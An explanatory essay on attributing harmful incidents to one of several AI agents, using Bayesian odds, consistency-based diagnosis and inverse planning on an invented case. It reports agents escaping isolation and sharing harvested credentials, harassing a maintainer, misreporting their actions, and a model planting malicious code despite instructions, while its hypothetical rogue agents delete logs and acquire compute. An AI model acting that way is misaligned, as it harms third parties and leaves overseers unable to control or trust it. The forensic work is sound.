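# Working out which AI agent caused a series of incidents

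## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and sometimes spending money. Organisations run many agents side by side, often on the same machines and with overlapping permissions. Harmful events sometimes occur on those machines, and attribution means identifying which agent caused them. The investigator typically has a few unexplained events, a short list of agents that had the opportunity, and no witness. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, the company had to publish its first disclosure without knowing which model had attacked it, as Willison recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

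An *incident* here is a harmful event caused by an unidentified agent. An *observation* is anything on record about an incident, including the absence of something expected, such as a gap in a log.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a study that rebuilt agent incidents in test environments and ran five models through them, disregards the agents' own accounts because agents misreport their actions. It uses the transcripts only to establish what an agent could see before it acted. An agent's denial or confession is another observation to explain.

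Published guidance on agent incidents tends to assume that the responsible agent is already known. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of an incident into system factors (such as bad training data), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page that the agent read) and cognitive errors (such as a misunderstood request). They also list the records that would help tell these apart: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. In one of their examples, an agent with remote access to its user's computer altered the system until the computer no longer worked. The agent's identity was hardly in doubt, so the analysis had to explain why it acted as it did. The same records help identify an unknown agent, but there is less existing work on how to do that. *Open Problems in AI Incident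 Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still nascent in AI safety, even for explaining why incidents happen.

### Models, agents, instances and operators

People use "the AI" to mean several things that an investigator has to keep apart. The *model* is the trained network, a large collection of numerical weights, that produces an agent's decisions. The *harness*, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding, is the software around the model. It supplies tools and memory, and it runs the loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. An *agent* is a model running in a harness and taking actions to complete a task.

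An *instance* is one running copy of an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares instances to the processes on a computer, because the program is the same each time but every running copy has its own history, tools and memory. Many instances can share one model. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deployed the agent.

A *rogue agent* takes harmful actions that its operator did not authorise, or works for an operator who wants the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) gives an example of each. In one, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work and escalates to harassment. In the other, a fraudster uses an agent to run romance scams on hundreds of people, each of whom sees only the invented persona. In both cases, the victim learns little from the harm about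 what the operator wanted.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks which agent caused an incident may want to identify the model, the running deployment, or the operator. A developer needs to know the model to retrain it, a system administrator needs to know the running deployment to stop the damage, and a court needs to know the operator.

Computer security has long faced a similar ambiguity. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. He imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco that comes from the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which a man named George is controlling from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group, whose leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence.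 Technical traces may lead to the computer in Greece, but they do not prove that George was using it. They also can't establish on whose behalf he acted, which Lin regards as partly a legal and political judgement. He adds that in practice each answer often yields clues to the next. The same holds for agents, though an agent complicates his scheme because what sits "at the keyboard" is software that makes its own choices.

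Even after an investigator identifies the model, thousands of instances of it may be running for different users, and Chan and colleagues point out that instances of the same model can behave differently. Identifying the model is also hard when the only evidence is the harm. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, all five models caused harm in 18 replications, none did in 51, and only some did in the other 39. So in 69 of the 108 replications, knowing whether harm occurred would not have helped an investigator work out which of the five was running. This is a coarse test, since two models can do the same damage in recognisably different ways, and the researchers had designed each environment around a particular hazard. Still, it is a reason not to conclude that a model caused an incident just because it could have.

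Even when the deployment is known, its operator may not be. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. A volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent published an 1,100-word attack on him. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) preserves his account of what followed. Everyone could see the agent's accounts and posts, but nobody knew whose agent it was. In an earlier post in the database, the maintainer noted that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in, which he took as good evidence that no human was doing the typing. The operator eventually came forward anonymously and explained that the agent had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The question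 of which model was responsible may therefore not have a single answer.

The maintainer then estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Part of his evidence was that the attack stayed online after the agent had apologised for it, which suggested that no operator was watching. His estimates add up to 100%, so they assign no probability to explanations he had not thought of.

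Identifying the operator would not be enough to identify the agent either, since one operator may run many agents. Identifying the operator is also often difficult because of what Chocron and colleagues call the observability gap. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them, while the company hosting the model sees the account and the model's inputs and outputs but not what the agent did in the outside world. They propose planting a distinctive piece of text, a *canary*, where the agent will read it (an odd reference code in a support message, for instance), and then asking the hosting company to search a narrow window of its logs for that text. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to evade it. But it requires a hosted model and an agent that is still reading what others write. If the incidents are already over and no canary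 was in place at the time, the investigator has to reason from the evidence that remains.

### An early version of the question

Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, described this problem before today's AI agents existed. They assumed that the incident was confirmed and the perpetrator unknown, set aside direct identifiers such as network addresses, and asked how likely a given AI suspect was to have made the observed decisions, compared with other models.

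The researchers knew of no publicly disclosed AI system built to do harm, so they made up a case in which a delivery drone drops its parcel when its camera recognises a landing pad, and an attacker may have retrained it to drop the parcel on a person. They trained small image-recognition networks, 30 for each of three versions. The first version had not been tampered with. In the second, the attacker had replaced the images that trigger the drop. In the third, the attacker had added new trigger images and kept the legitimate ones.

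All three kinds of network had an overall error of 44%, so general performance didn't distinguish them. On images that ought to trigger the drop, the honest networks erred 40% of the time and those with replaced images 99% of the time, which exposes the attacker who replaced images. The networks with added images erred 42% of the time, close to the honest rate. A different test, using images resembling the attacker's targets, did distinguish them. Honest networks failed to trigger the drop on 99% of these images, compared with only 43% for the networks with added images. However, an investigator has to know which images to try, and Schneider and Breitinger treat finding them as the central difficulty.

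These were small, inaccurate networks, very different from an agent with shell access and a credit card. But for agents too, a test helps to tell two suspects apart only if they would respond to it differently.

### From best explanation to odds

People reason like this without any mathematics. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), someone walks into the kitchen in the morning, finds a plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton, and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, but that explanation is more contrived. This pattern of reasoning is called *inference to the best explanation*. In Gilbert Harman's 1965 wording, which Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* reproduces, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other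 hypothesis would. The conclusion is never certain, and a new fact can overturn it. Philosophers also have no agreed account of what makes one explanation "better" than another. Bas van Fraassen objected that the winner may only be "the best of a bad lot", since the true explanation may not be among those considered.

Probability theory offers a way to measure "better". Call each agent, or set of agents, under consideration as the author of the incidents a *candidate*. The *likelihood* of an observation is its probability if a given candidate is the author. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the observation is under one candidate than under another. A candidate's *prior* is its probability before the observations are taken into account, and its *posterior* is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest when written in odds:

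posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose two agents, X and Y, take turns running on a server, and X runs one night in seven. A file disappears one night, and the record of which agent was running is lost. X deletes files of that kind on 90% of its nights, and Y does so on 30% of its nights.

- Prior odds of X against Y: 1/6. Likelihood ratio: 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.
- Posterior odds: 1/6 × 3 = 1/2, so the probability that X was running is 1/3.

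The missing file triples the odds that X is the culprit, but Y is still more likely. X deletes such files 90% of the time, which is the probability of the evidence if X is the culprit, not the probability that X is the culprit given the evidence. *The logical structure of expert evidence in court* (2024) warns that confusing the two can lead to the prosecutor's fallacy, and compares this to mistaking a medical test's sensitivity (how often it detects the disease in people who have it) for the chance that a person who tests positive is sick. Under the European guideline for forensic reports, as presented by NIST, the US standards institute, the expert avoids this confusion by reporting a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the findings support one proposition against another, and giving no opinion on which proposition is true.

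The last step of the calculation, from odds of 1/2 to a probability of 1/3, assumes that only X or Y could have deleted the file. If that is in doubt, the list needs a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that none of the listed candidates is the true explanation. This only partly answers van Fraassen because, as the encyclopedia points out, "none of the above" makes no concrete predictions, so any likelihood an investigator gives it is partly a guess.

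### The running example

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A company runs three agents on shared systems. A is a coding agent, B a purchasing agent and C a research agent. O, for "other", is the catch-all. Four incidents have come to light, and nobody saw who caused them:

- E1: a new administrator account on a build server, the machine that turns source code into finished software
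- E2: a small payment to an outside cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power
- E3: deleted log entries
- E4: a message asking that same provider for more capacity

The table gives the likelihood of each incident under each candidate.

| Incident | A (coding) | B (purchasing) | C (research) | O (something else) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: new administrator account | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
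| E2: payment to cloud provider | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| E3: deleted log entries | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| E4: request for more capacity | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The first entry means that if A were the rogue agent, an incident like E1 would occur with probability 0.3. It does not mean that A has a 30% chance of being guilty, and the rows and columns need not add up to 1. The useful comparison is along a row. E1 is one and a half times as probable under A as under C, because 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Under B it has one chance in a thousand, which makes E1 a *key event*, an incident that at least one candidate could hardly have caused. The deleted log entries have the same likelihood under A, B and C, so they can't help anyone choose among those three, even though they may look like the most sinister item of the four.

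Each column is based on the assumption that a single agent caused all four incidents, which may be false. The table also doesn't include priors, which have to come from other information, such as how many instances of each agent were running at the time and how often agents of each kind have misbehaved before.

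## Ruling out candidates that cannot account for a key event

An investigator can often shorten the list of candidates early by starting with the event that the fewest of them could have caused. In the company's case that is E1, the new administrator account on the build server. Most agents can send a message to a cloud provider, but to create an administrator account on the build server, an agent needs access to the server, the ability to run the right commands, an instance running at the right time, and knowledge that the server exists.

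The next step is to check every candidate against every requirement. Access can be checked in the company's account list, ability in the configuration of each agent's tools, timing in the record of which instances were running, and knowledge in the files and messages an agent had read. Writing the requirements down before looking at the candidates helps, because it is easy to think of one more requirement that happens to clear a favourite. A and C have accounts on the build server. B, the purchasing agent, has none, which is why E1 has a likelihood of only 0.001 under B.

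Bird's *Eliminative Abduction* describes how medical researchers went through the same steps in the early 1980s to find the cause of AIDS. They suspected recreational drugs, an immune system overloaded by familiar sexually transmitted diseases, an unknown bacterium or an unknown virus. Then doctors found the syndrome in haemophiliacs and in people who had received blood transfusions, including a twenty-month-old baby. These few unusual patients narrowed the list more than any number of typical ones could have. Neither drugs nor an active sex life could explain their illness. Bacteria couldn't explain the haemophiliacs' cases either, because their clotting agent came from filtered blood and filtration removes bacteria.

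### Contradicting the record

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave this kind of reasoning a formal definition, for use on faulty machines. His method starts from a system description (how the parts connect, and what each does when it works properly), a list of components, and some observations. A diagnosis is a smallest set of components that can be faulty, with all the others working normally, without contradicting the description or the observations. Write SD for the system description, OBS for the observations, AB(c) for "component c is abnormal" and Δ for the set of accused components. Then Δ is a diagnosis if it is a minimal set for which the following statements are consistent with one another:

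SD, OBS, AB(c) for every c in Δ, and not-AB(c) for every other c

Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. The inputs 1, 0 and 1 add up to two, or 10 in binary, so the sum digit should be 0 and the carry digit 1. Instead, the circuit produces a sum digit of 1 and a carry digit of 0. One of the gates feeds both outputs, and a fault in that gate alone would explain both errors. If any other gate were the only faulty one, at least one wrong digit would have come from working gates, which is a contradiction. So only one gate could have caused both errors alone, although faults in either of two pairs of gates would also explain them.

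For the company, the components are the three agents and "abnormal" means rogue. According to the description, creating an administrator on the build server requires an account there, which A and C have and B does not, and an agent that is not rogue creates no unauthorised administrators. If B alone were rogue, the new administrator account would not exist, because A and C would not have created it and B could not have. The account does exist, which rules out B. Assuming that A alone or C alone is rogue leads to no contradiction, so both remain candidates.

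That argument works only if the description also includes the condition that nobody other than A, B or C could have created the account, which is easy to leave out. Without that condition, B could be rogue while an outsider created the administrator account, and there would be no contradiction.

Reiter's definition also implies that a diagnosis exists whenever the description and the observations are consistent with each other. If every possible set of culprits, including all the agents together, leads to a contradiction, then either the description is wrong (the account list may be out of date, for example) or the observation is wrong (the "new" administrator may have been there all along).

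### Consistent with an incident, or predicting it

A candidate can pass Reiter's test without explaining anything. *Abductive diagnosis* is stricter. Poole's *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* defines it as diagnosis in which the hypothesis and background knowledge together imply the observations. Theseider Dupré's *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited* expresses the difference using sets. Let S be the set of values a hypothesis allows for some measurement, and O the set of values compatible with what the investigator observed. The hypothesis is consistent with the observation if S and O overlap, and implies it if S lies inside O. Since S is never empty, any hypothesis that passes the second test also passes the first, but one that leaves several outcomes open can pass the first and fail the second.

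Theseider Dupré gives the example of a tank filled by a pump, with a control system that regulates the outflow. When the pump weakens, less liquid comes in, and the control system responds by letting less out. The level may then keep falling below normal, hold steady or recover, depending on which change is larger. A weak pump is therefore consistent with every later trend in the level but doesn't imply any of them. It implies a recovery only if we also assume that the control system cut the outflow by more than the inflow had dropped.

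As with the tank, "C is rogue" is consistent with a payment to a cloud provider but does not imply one. "C is rogue and wants more computing power" comes closer, but it still doesn't imply a payment to this particular provider. Theseider Dupré takes a similar case from Henry Kautz's work on plan recognition, in which a plan to get food implies a trip to some supermarket but not which one. The two tests always give the same result only if the model of the system predicts every observable value exactly, and nobody has such a model for an AI agent.

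Ruling out an agent only when its guilt would contradict the evidence is safer than requiring that its guilt imply the incident. Under the stricter test, an investigator will discard a guilty agent whenever they understand that agent poorly. However, Poole points out that when nobody anticipated an observation, an investigator using the stricter test, called abductive diagnosis, is left with no diagnosis, which at least reveals a gap in the background knowledge. Consistency-based diagnosis, the weaker test, doesn't flag the observation because it contradicts nothing.

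Likelihoods cover the cases between the two tests. An observation has a likelihood of 0 under a hypothesis that contradicts it and 1 under a hypothesis that implies it. Every likelihood in the company's table is between 0 and 1, so the abductive test, applied strictly, would rule out all three agents, while the consistency test would keep them all, including B, whose likelihood of 0.001 is above 0.

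### How much depends on the account list

Reiter's test excluded B only because the description treated the account list as certain. Poole handles a similar problem, a voltmeter that may be slightly off, by making the error an explicit hypothesis with a limit on its size. If we treat the list the same way, "B has no account" becomes "the list has no account for B, and there is one chance in a thousand that the list is wrong", which is where the 0.001 comes from.

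Multiplying a candidate's four likelihoods gives the probability of all four incidents if that candidate is the author, provided the incidents are independent given the author.

- C: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0012
- B, if the list is wrong with probability 0.001: 0.001 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.000024
- B, if the list is wrong with probability 0.05: 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0012

With the original figure, the incidents are 50 times as probable under C as under B. With the second figure, they are equally probable under both, even though nobody has learned anything new about B's behaviour. The other three incidents alone are four times as probable under B as under C, so the account list is the only reason to rule B out.

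The company could test the 0.001 figure by comparing a sample of entries with the accounts that actually exist on its servers, but it would need a large sample. If 3% of the entries were wrong, a check of 100 would still find no errors about one time in twenty. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that B would have created the administrator if it had access. If B would have done so only one time in five, the list would have to be wrong a quarter of the time before B was as strong a candidate as C.

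Even if the list is correct, B could have got onto the server by finding a password in a file or getting one from another agent. In the Hugging Face intrusion, by OpenAI's account, agents escaped an environment intended to isolate them from the internet. One of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and made them available to other agents. An investigator who began by ruling out every agent without permission to use the internet would have ruled out the ones responsible. Many of OpenAI's research workloads also shared a single credential for an internal service, so an investigator could not identify an agent from the use of that credential alone.

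The number to enter for B is therefore the probability that it gained access by any route. In a company where agents share credentials, that probability may be closer to 0.05 than to 0.001.

The investigator should not enter zero. B's product would then be zero whatever the other incidents were, and no later evidence could raise it, not even a recording of B logging in to the build server. Avoiding such zeros is known as Cromwell's rule, which Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* traces to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. The statistician Dennis Lindley, whom Statistics How To quotes, recommended keeping a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind. Zero is right when the event is impossible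 for the candidate, as it is for an agent that did not yet exist. But if the only evidence for that is a deployment date in a log, a small number is better, because the log may be wrong.

Bird thinks that strict elimination does happen, and cites Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s who wanted to know why childbed fever killed so many more women in one maternity ward than in the other. One suggestion was that the priest frightened the women by walking through the ward on his way to the dying. The priest took another route and deaths did not fall, which Bird counts as a refutation. Alex Broadbent replied that the priest's effect might be delayed, or that his sudden absence might have alarmed the women just as much. These explanations are far-fetched, but Broadbent is right that they leave the hypothesis with a very small likelihood rather than zero.

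### Missing traces

Investigators easily confuse evidence of what an agent could do, such as an account list, with evidence of what it did, such as a login history. Finding no record of agent B on the server does not by itself rule B out, because a record may not have been kept.

Poole's strict rule is that if a cause always produces a certain symptom, the absence of the symptom eliminates the cause. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, considers symptoms that are only probable. If a trace is more probable when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, failing to find the trace lowers the probability of the hypothesis. In that case, the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false. However, someone must have looked for the trace and must take into account everything else they know. Stephens gives the example of finding no bear tracks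 in the snow around a cabin. This normally suggests that no bear has been by, but it suggests nothing if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks.

One of the company's four incidents is the deletion of log entries, which makes a missing entry weaker evidence that an agent did not log in. Suppose that a login to the server leaves a line in the log 95% of the time, and that an agent which stays away never leaves one. With the log intact, the probability of finding no line is 0.05 if the agent logged in and 1 if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the agent not having logged in. Now suppose that the deletions removed nine lines in ten from that night. A login would leave a surviving line only 9.5% of the time, so the probability of finding none after a login would be 0.905. The ratio would drop to about 1.1, making the missing line almost worthless as evidence.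 Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, which used public data to examine reported rogue activity by OpenAI agents. Because some records were erased or inaccessible, they could not rule out access to sensitive data.

A log that is complete for the nights before and after the night in question may still be incomplete for that night. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* discusses a geological argument that makes the same kind of inference. Rocks that form where one tectonic plate slides under another are missing from a long stretch of the Earth's history. Robert Stern argues that they never formed in that stretch, since evidence of plate movement survives from the periods on either side. The objection is that something peculiar to the middle period may have destroyed them. That is only a bare possibility for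 the rocks, but if someone has tampered with a log, the first thing to suspect is that they removed entries from the night in question.

Brewer thinks an absence can be worth treating as evidence even when there was little reason to expect a trace, because doing so pushes researchers to find out whether traces would have survived. That is a good reason to look for a backup of the log, but it doesn't increase the likelihood ratio.

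### Sherlock Holmes's maxim

"Eliminate the impossible, and whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth." Bird sets the maxim out as a deductive argument with three premises:

1. The fact in question has an explanation.
2. The hypotheses on the list are the only ones that could explain it.
3. The evidence has falsified all of them except one.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. In the company's case, the first premise is safe enough for any single incident, since administrator accounts don't appear by themselves. It is less safe for the four incidents together, which may not all be the work of one agent. The third premise is false, because B is unlikely but not impossible, and even ruling B out completely would leave both A and C.

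The second premise is open to van Fraassen's objection about the bad lot, and Smeenk's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) notes that unforeseeable alternatives have undone influential arguments of this kind. In the AIDS case, something other than a virus could also have passed through the filter, and Bird holds that the isolation of a particular virus in 1983 settled the matter. In reply to the objection, he argues that to know a list is complete, one need only consider the possibilities that could easily have been true, not every logical possibility. For example, either McCain or Obama could easily have won the 2008 election, but Ralph Nader could not. This seems right for a server with a few accounts and a reliable list of them. It is much less reassuring where agents acquire credentials as they work, because it is then hard to tell which possibilities are remote.

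Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth, however improbable, can fail when the eliminations are uncertain. Suppose two agents are the only candidates and are equally likely suspects at first. An investigator clears the first because of a record that has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If the record is wrong, that agent would certainly have caused the incident. The second agent had a one in ten thousand chance of causing it. An investigator following Holmes's rule would blame the second agent, although the first is ten times as likely to be responsible. Investigators should therefore recheck the records when the last remaining explanation is less probable than an error in them.

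Elimination can also narrow down the possible causes without identifying the right one, a limit that Semmelweis overstepped. After he had the medical students wash their hands in chlorinated water, the death rate in their ward fell from 9.92% to 3.57%, close to the other ward's 3.05%. That was excellent evidence that something on the students' hands was responsible. Semmelweis went on to insist that it was matter from corpses, but his comparison had not singled that out, and Bird notes that the claim was strictly false. Similarly, the new administrator account is evidence that an agent with access to the build server was responsible, but it barely distinguishes between the two agents that have access.

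To separate these candidates, the investigator needs an incident with different requirements. Smeenk describes how physicists distinguish theories of gravity that agree under one set of conditions by testing them under another, where their predictions differ. The payment, E2, required a way to spend money and a reason to spend it, but no access to the build server. It is five times as probable under C as under A.

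## Predicting what each candidate would have done

A real investigator can estimate likelihoods like those in the company's table by predicting what each agent would have done. They can either work out what an agent with a certain goal would find worth doing, or run a copy of the agent in the same situation. Counting past cases would be simpler, but no company has records of hundreds of rogue research agents.

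### Working backwards from goals

Planning goes from a goal to actions, and *inverse planning* goes from actions back to a goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. To compare such explanations, they use Bayes' rule:

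P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

They calculate the likelihood, the first factor on the right, by assuming that agents usually take an efficient route to their goals. A number called β sets how strongly an agent favors efficient routes. An agent with a high β nearly always takes the most efficient route, while one with a β of zero chooses at random.

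To see whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, stopping at various points to ask which goal the dot was heading for. The wall in the dot's way was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others. When the dot walked around a wall with a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal just behind the wall, because a dot heading there would have gone through the gap. With a solid wall, the same path didn't count against that goal. The version of the model that best matched people's answers allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. These results show that the formula resembles human judgement, but not that either is right about a real agent.

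An investigator can use the same reasoning about the gap. An agent's action is informative only when compared with what else the agent could have done.

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, used automatic planning software to make such comparisons. At first, they accepted a goal as an explanation only if an optimal plan for it contained the observed actions. This test was too strict. In one of their later examples, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six destinations. Its path isn't part of a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method would rule out all six, including the one where the agent ends up.

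Their 2010 method, which Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, set out, gives each goal a probability instead. For each goal G, the software finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that doesn't. Call their costs c(G, O) and c(G, not-O). The method assumes that the probability of each alternative shrinks exponentially with its cost. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the likelihood is:

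P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD)), where D = c(G, not-O) − c(G, O)

D is how much the agent saves by doing what the investigator observed. If D is 0, the likelihood is one half. The likelihood approaches 1 as D increases, and it is below one half when D is negative, which means the observed actions were a detour.

Suppose that each of the company's agents, if rogue, would try to get more computing power, and that plans with fewer steps count as better.

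- A already works on the build server and could run extra jobs there in 2 steps. It could also find a payment key stored in the company's code and rent capacity outside, in 9 steps.
- B has a company card and could rent capacity in 4 steps, or sign up for a free trial in 3.
- C could borrow idle machines from another team in 6 steps, or get hold of a card number and rent capacity in 10.

With β set to 0.55, the formula gives the likelihoods of the payment, E2, that appear in the company's table:

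| Candidate | Cheapest plan with the payment | Cheapest plan without it | D | Likelihood of E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (coding) | 9 steps | 2 steps | −7 | 0.02 |
| B (purchasing) | 4 steps | 3 steps | −1 | 0.4 |
| C (research) | 10 steps | 6 steps | −4 | 0.1 |

The payment points to C, even though A could have made it in fewer steps. A had a much easier way to get what it wanted, so if A were the culprit, it probably wouldn't have made the payment. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) has an example with the same structure. In that example, a method that looks only for the easiest plan containing the observed actions picks the wrong hypothesis, because it ignores the even easier plan that the agent passed up.

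The result depends heavily on β. The payment is only 1.6 times as probable under C as under A when β is 0.2, but 20 times as probable when β is 1. An investigator could estimate β from logs of an agent's ordinary work by checking how often it takes a longer route than necessary. But that estimate may not hold when the agent is trying to avoid attention, because it may then be willing to take extra steps.

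The formula also considers only the best plan that includes the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if four plans for a goal tie for best and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a likelihood of one half, when one quarter would be more sensible. The same problem would arise for a company that could choose from several cloud providers, since only one of them received the payment.

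It is also uncertain whether the agents wanted computing power. If several goals are possible, the likelihood for a candidate is an average over them, weighted by how probable each goal is for that agent. If C had an even chance of wanting computing power, and no other reason to pay a cloud provider, its likelihood would fall from 0.1 to 0.05.

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on a simulated hacker attacking a set of servers. The hacker had 15 possible goals on average, each a combination of attacks. With only a tenth of the hacker's actions visible, the true goal always ranked first or tied for first, and fewer than two goals on average shared the top rank. With half visible, the true goal always ranked first alone. However, the hacker in this test always followed an optimal plan, the starting state was fully known, and every action had a predictable effect.

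### Agents that plan badly

Real agents can make mistakes that make their goals impossible. In a maze where each key opens one door, an agent that wants a blue gem might use its only key on the nearest door and then need another key that it can no longer reach. Ramírez and Geffner's method assumes that the goal is always achievable, so it can't explain such mistakes.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by modelling the agent's planning as well as its actions. The modelled agent searches for a plan until it runs out of a limited, randomly chosen budget. It then carries out the most promising partial plan and searches again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a large set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As new actions come in, it extends each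 guess and gives more weight to those that match the actions. In the maze, the method correctly infers that the agent's goal is the blue gem when the agent opens that first door, even though opening it was a mistake.

On a version of the hacking problem with 20 possible goals, their method ranked the true goal first 65% of the time after a quarter of the actions and 87% after half. A conventional method, which has to work out the ideal behaviour for every goal in advance, stayed at 5%, no better than guessing, because the calculation was too large to finish properly. When the researchers showed the conventional method the agent's path beforehand, it reached 94% and 100% at the same two points. So on this problem, their method's advantage was mainly that it needed less computation.

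The hackers in that test, at least those that made mistakes, planned exactly as the method assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried the method on agents that planned differently, using two other problems. Three quarters of the way through each attempt, it identified the goals of five human volunteers 79% of the time in a maze and 73% of the time in a puzzle where players stack lettered blocks into words. When the block-stacking agent used a very crude way of judging its progress, accuracy fell to 43%. None of the agents was a language model.

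This matters for AI agents because they often act before they have a complete plan, hit an obstacle and try something else. A perfect planner that wanted computing power would have ordered enough the first time. E4, the request for more capacity from the provider the company had already paid, makes more sense if the agent bought a little, found that it wasn't enough, and asked for more. An investigator who assumes flawless planning would give E4 too low a likelihood under every candidate, and the error would be largest for the agent that plans worst.

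But every figure in this approach depends on the investigator's guesses about the candidates' goals and how much effort they would spend on them. An agent that can work all night may not avoid long plans, and some harmful actions come from a misread instruction rather than a harmful goal.

### Running the suspect

Investigators can sometimes test copies of an AI agent, which they can't do with a human suspect. They rebuild the situation as it stood before the incident, run each candidate in it many times, and count how often the behaviour appears.

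The exact incident will almost never recur in the runs, so the investigator has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. "A payment of this amount to this provider" would probably never appear in any agent's runs, and "spending money" would be too common to tell the agents apart. A definition such as "a payment to an outside provider of computing power" is more useful. It is best to settle the definition before the runs, because an investigator who has seen the results may be tempted to choose one that fits a favourite suspect.

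The frequencies from reruns also need care, because the company's likelihoods assume that the candidate is the rogue agent, and a rerun doesn't. Suppose the company runs C 1,000 times, and C goes rogue in 50 runs and pays an outside provider in 5 of those. The likelihood of the payment if C is rogue is 5/50, or 0.1. The overall frequency, 5/1,000, already includes C's tendency to go rogue. An investigator can use either figure in Bayes' rule, but with the second must leave that tendency out of the prior to avoid counting it twice.

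After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, proposed letting outside investigators do reruns like these. They would run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also asked for complete transcripts or the original environments, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggested *ablations*, in which a developer removes part of the training data, retrains the model and looks for a change in behaviour. Searches of training data and ablations help explain why a model misbehaves, while the transcripts, environments and reruns would also help identify which model it was.

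### The AI Security Institute's reruns

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has carried out the most detailed study of this kind so far. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The model had internet access, and it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project, using fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates why it did this. The researchers already knew which model was responsible, but an investigator with several suspects could use much of their method.

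On long tasks, a harness periodically replaces the model's full history with a summary to save room. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and corrected wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then made nine versions with up to 16 further clarifications, such as that the maintainer had no connection with the exercise. Each model continued from each version 25 times, for 225 runs in all, with up to 50 turns per run. A second AI system, which had no internet access, made up the results of the model's commands using information from the original transcripts, so that nobody outside could be harmed.

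Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Across the ten models in this analysis, the models continued the attack in 42% of runs, counting preparation as continuing.

Editing only one part of a summary is a good way to find out what an agent's behaviour depended on, and it would help an investigator who isn't sure what a suspect had read. But these runs start too late for attribution. They measure how often a model continues an attack that a summary written by Mythos 5 describes as already under way. Another model might continue that plan even if it wouldn't have come up with it. To compare suspects, the investigator would have to start each one from its own records, at a point before the first harmful step.

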